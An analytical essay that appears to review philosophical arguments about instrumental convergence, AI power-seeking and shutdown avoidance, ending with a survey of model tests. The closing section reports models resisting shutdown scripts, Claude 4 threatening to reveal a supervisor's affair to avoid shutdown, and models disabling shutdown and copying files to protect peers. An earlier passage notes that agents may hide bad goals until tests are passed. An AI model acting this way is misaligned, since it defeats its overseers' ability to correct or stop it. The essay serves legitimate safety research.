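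An agent would go that far only if its values differed from ours in particular ways. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. According to Thorstad, a machine would be more dangerous if it put far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or if it valued something else so much that achievable gains outweighed that harm. For example, if a machine counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each planet it converts into paperclips as a gain of 1, converting 1,001 planets outweighs the loss. Researchers have trained agents that learned the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests the keys opened, but Thorstad argues that no known case comes close to the misalignment the argument needs.

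### How much power an agent has reason to seek

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative. It is natural to say that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing can't always be that baseline. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing further. Doing nothing then promotes the goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed baselines.

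A true claim about what an agent has reason to do can sound much more alarming than it is, depending on the alternative to which the action is compared. In Sharadin's example, almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Nobody needs to fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. The worrying claim is that almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

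A defender could reply that extra resources nearly always help a little. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of achieving its goal with moderate resources and a 99.9% chance with extreme ones. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent prefers extreme resources, but they add only 0.009 to its expected utility. Even a mild dislike of the steps needed to get them might outweigh that gain. Sharadin also suspects that reasons of this kind are usually very weak.

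The reply is much stronger for open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, because no moderate amount of resources is enough for them. Sharadin suggests that giving every agent a basic income could spare them from having to choose between extreme resources and none. That might satisfy an agent that wants to buy gum, but it wouldn't satisfy one that wants to calculate as many digits as possible. The danger therefore depends on how common open-ended goals are, and Sharadin sees no reason to expect most of a superintelligent agent's goals to require extreme resources. The orbit theorems also compare only two options at a time, so even if most preference orderings rank staying on above shutdown, agents with those orderings might be content with very little power afterwards.

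### Avoiding shutdown and seeking control

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", because their clearest results are about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on a result about seeking control. Resistance to shutdown helps rebut the objection that we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the machine would try. The chess robot could block its off switch and then go back to playing chess, without disempowering humanity.

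Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers whether their theorems might support this, since agents that want to keep their options open may need as many resources as they can get. He replies that people also value their options but wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe to preserve them.

He accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. An agent could plausibly see it that way if its operators were determined to switch it off. But an agent might also avoid shutdown by being useful or by hiding a copy of itself, and the theorems don't determine which method would be best.

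The objection applies less to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorems are about taking resources, and to Tarsney, whose argument is about near-absolute power. In an earlier draft, Thorstad allows that premises like those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares might establish the dangerous conclusion, but he thinks they would do so through familiar assumptions about how an agent weighs competing values, not through instrumental convergence.

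Even an agent that normally avoids shutdown may accept it when asked. In a separate paper, Thorstad discusses Thornley's theorem about an agent that can affect whether someone presses its off button. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise. Thorstad compares this agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A machine might similarly take a request to shut down as a sign that carrying on would be disastrous, or it might prefer to do what people ask.

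This is plausible for a machine that cares about people. But if a machine's utility function is drawn at random, learning what people want from a request usually gives it no evidence about whether the future will be good by its own standard. Thorstad's answer therefore works only if premise 3 is false, or at least if training gives the machine some concern for people.

### An agent and its relabelled values

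Thorstad's deeper objection is that facts about relabelled values are "motivationally inert", meaning they are of little help in predicting how an agent will behave. He illustrates this with the two-room environment. The table lists the values of the environment's eight states in this order: shutdown, start, left entrance, the two inner states on the left, right entrance, and the two inner states on the right.

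| Values | What a patient agent does |
|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) | shuts down |
| (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3) | enters the right room |
| (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1) | enters the left room |

The last two rows are relabelled versions of the first. If the agent cares about its long-run average reward, shutdown is uniquely best in only about 19% of the full orbit. But an agent with the values in the first row will shut down, no matter how many agents with relabelled values would not.

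The natural argument for treating the other versions as relevant is that the agent could easily have had them. On this view, slightly different training might have produced an agent that resists shutdown, and we were lucky to get one that shuts down. Thorstad tests this idea on his own choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values gives someone who slightly enjoys robbery and thinks helping old ladies is terrible. Some people may have had such values, but he doesn't think he could easily have been one of them.

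Adding more options doesn't change this. Suppose Thorstad could also blackmail the old lady, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. In three quarters of the orbit, one of the crimes now has the highest utility, but Thorstad is hardly any more likely to commit one.

Thorstad argues that a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. The orthogonality thesis suggests the reply that a machine could understand this and not care. In an earlier draft, Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but insists that anyone who expects a machine to lack the motivation must give an argument for this.

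His own evidence is mostly about understanding. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that AI would take every instruction literally, but a model's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence about what it would do with real power.

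### What the count can still do

The best reply to the charge of inertness is that the count describes our ignorance about an agent rather than how the agent came to have its preferences. Tarsney uses random utilities in this way. Someone who knows only that an agent is coherent, and has to predict what it will do in the two-room environment, has some reason to expect it to avoid shutdown. The case of the old lady seems so different because we already know a lot about people, including that very few of them would rob her.

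If the count represents ignorance, we should revise the odds it gives us when we get evidence. Suppose it gives odds of 10 to 1 that a machine would avoid shutdown, and the machine then passes a test that machines willing to shut down are 20 times as likely to pass as machines that would avoid it. The odds fall to 1 to 2, a 33% probability that the machine would avoid shutdown. If we had started with even odds, the probability would now be about 5%. To reduce it to 1%, we would need evidence ten times as strong starting from the count as starting from even odds.

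This is one way to understand the claim that the count shifts the burden of proof. It fits Tarsney's premise that it is hard to be very confident before deployment that a default tendency has been removed. Tests may also provide weaker evidence than in the example, because a machine with bad goals has a reason to hide them until it has passed.

Developers don't start from complete ignorance. Thorstad objects that theorems which assume nothing about developers show at most that developers should use some judgement. This is a good objection to using the count as a final estimate. How much the estimate should fall depends on how well developers can control the preferences a machine ends up with, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether this will be hard.

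Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe, because governments and donors are acting on a very strong claim. This is compatible with Tarsney's position. Someone who thinks machines will probably disempower humanity needs a positive argument, and so does someone who is nearly certain that a particular machine is safe. The count is more useful for challenging that near-certainty than for supporting the prediction of disempowerment.

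Tarsney's remark that a 50% chance of power-seeking would be worrying enough also lowers the standard the count has to meet. If the stakes are high enough, it doesn't matter much whether power-seekers are a majority or a large minority. However, the remark is most persuasive if the 50% refers to dangerous power-seeking. If, for example, half of agents would seek power, a tenth of those would try to disempower humanity, and a fifth of those would succeed, the risk of disempowerment is 1%. That is still an enormous risk with everyone's future at stake, but it is much lower than 50%.

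### When one agent's power reduces another's

An agent can gain power without taking any from people. In Tarsney's example, some friends who all like mushrooms and green peppers are ordering a pizza together. They are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them can therefore bring about any possible order, so they all have absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, at the same time.

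This is possible because his definition takes everyone else's dispositions as given. If power instead means what a person can guarantee *whatever the others do*, it is limited, and one person's gain can be another's loss. For example, if one friend can guarantee a plain mushroom pizza with probability *p*, nobody else can guarantee a plain pepper pizza with a probability above 1 − *p*. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous whenever agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

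Turner makes a related point in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. Imagine a universe divided into two halves that can never affect each other. Someone in the left half gives a machine in the right half a utility function, and after that there is no contact. The machine's utility for a whole history *h* is a sum:

*U*(*h*) = *U*ₗₑ𝑓ₜ(*h*) + *U*ᵣᵢ₉ₕₜ(*h*)

The machine cannot change the left-hand term, so that term acts as a constant. A machine that chooses by the causal effects of its actions has no reason to harm the people on the left or seek power over them. Turner notes that some other decision theories might lead the machine to threaten them anyway.

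A commenter replied that the machine might still want to preserve itself, improve its mind and technology, and gather resources in its own half. This is right, so instrumental convergence could be true in Turner's universe without endangering anyone on the left. Turner thinks the usual inference of harm from convergence and the presence of humans is generally correct but not always valid. In the real world, people and machines share land, energy and computers, so conflict is much easier to imagine. But predicting conflict also requires the premise that the machine can do better by taking what people need than by leaving it alone or trading for it.

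Losing some power also needn't be a catastrophe. Thorstad cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and argues that many cases would fall well short of catastrophe.

### Agents that dislike seeking power

An agent might also enjoy or dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney treats the two as equally likely in an agent we know nothing about. Suppose power is worth 1 unit to every agent as a means to its other goals, and each agent's attitude to seeking it is drawn from a bell curve. An agent then seeks power unless its aversion is greater than 1 unit.

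| Average attitude | Standard deviation | Share that seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84% |
| 0 | 3 | 63% |
| 0 | 10 | 54% |
| −2 | 1 | 16% |

In the first three rows, aversion to power is as common as attraction to it, and the share of agents that seek power is never below one half. In the last row, aversion is more common, perhaps because developers have tried to train it into their agents, and the share falls below one half. Tarsney's symmetry assumption is therefore reasonable if we know nothing about the agent, but not if we know that its developers have had some success in making it averse to power.

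Thornley argues that training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button would be difficult. Thorstad replies that developers need this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That is fair, but training would still have to produce the general concern for people that makes the specific aversion unnecessary. An aversion must also cover the right actions, since an agent that refuses to take control itself might still build another agent that will.

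### Tests of trained models

Tests can provide more direct evidence about the agents that developers build. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports a test of whether language models resist being shut down before they finish a task. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

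The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown to the user's prompt reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Schlatter et al. found that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's prompt. Some models resisted up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to comply.

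Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That reason would hardly reassure an agent mainly concerned with survival, so confusion about the instructions probably explains much of the original result.

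Some cases are harder to explain as confusion. In a widely reported test, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes models that disabled shutdown processes and copied a model's files elsewhere to protect themselves or another model. Every model in the study did something of this kind, although nobody had given them the goal of protecting any model.

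In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, four models faced decisions about shutdown. Adding a peer model to the scenario raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Tests of broader power-seeking have found less of it. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested seven leading models under four conditions and found signs of power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks on average, and fewer after correction for scoring bias. The behaviour showed up readily when the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, so the test could detect it. The contrast with the shutdown results supports Thorstad's point that resisting shutdown and seeking control are different, though the studies used different models and tasks.

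These results are almost no evidence about premise 2. The tested models all learned from human writing, and developers then trained them to be useful, so they are not a representative sample of possible agents. Training to finish tasks might lead a model to get around a shutdown script, and training to follow instructions might lead it to comply, whether or not most possible preferences favour gaining power.

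We can learn much more about premise 3 from the tests. If one sentence in a prompt can reduce o3's resistance from about 90% to 2%, its behaviour depends heavily on what it learned about instructions in training, and we wouldn't expect that from a utility function drawn at random. Protecting another model has no obvious use for the task a user has set, so it also looks more like something a model picked up in training than a step towards an arbitrary goal. However, evading shutdown to finish a set of maths problems is very close to what the chess robot does. Models may therefore act on instrumental reasons in some situations, but as Thorstad points out, nobody in Schlatter et al.'s experiment would have been significantly harmed if a model had kept running.
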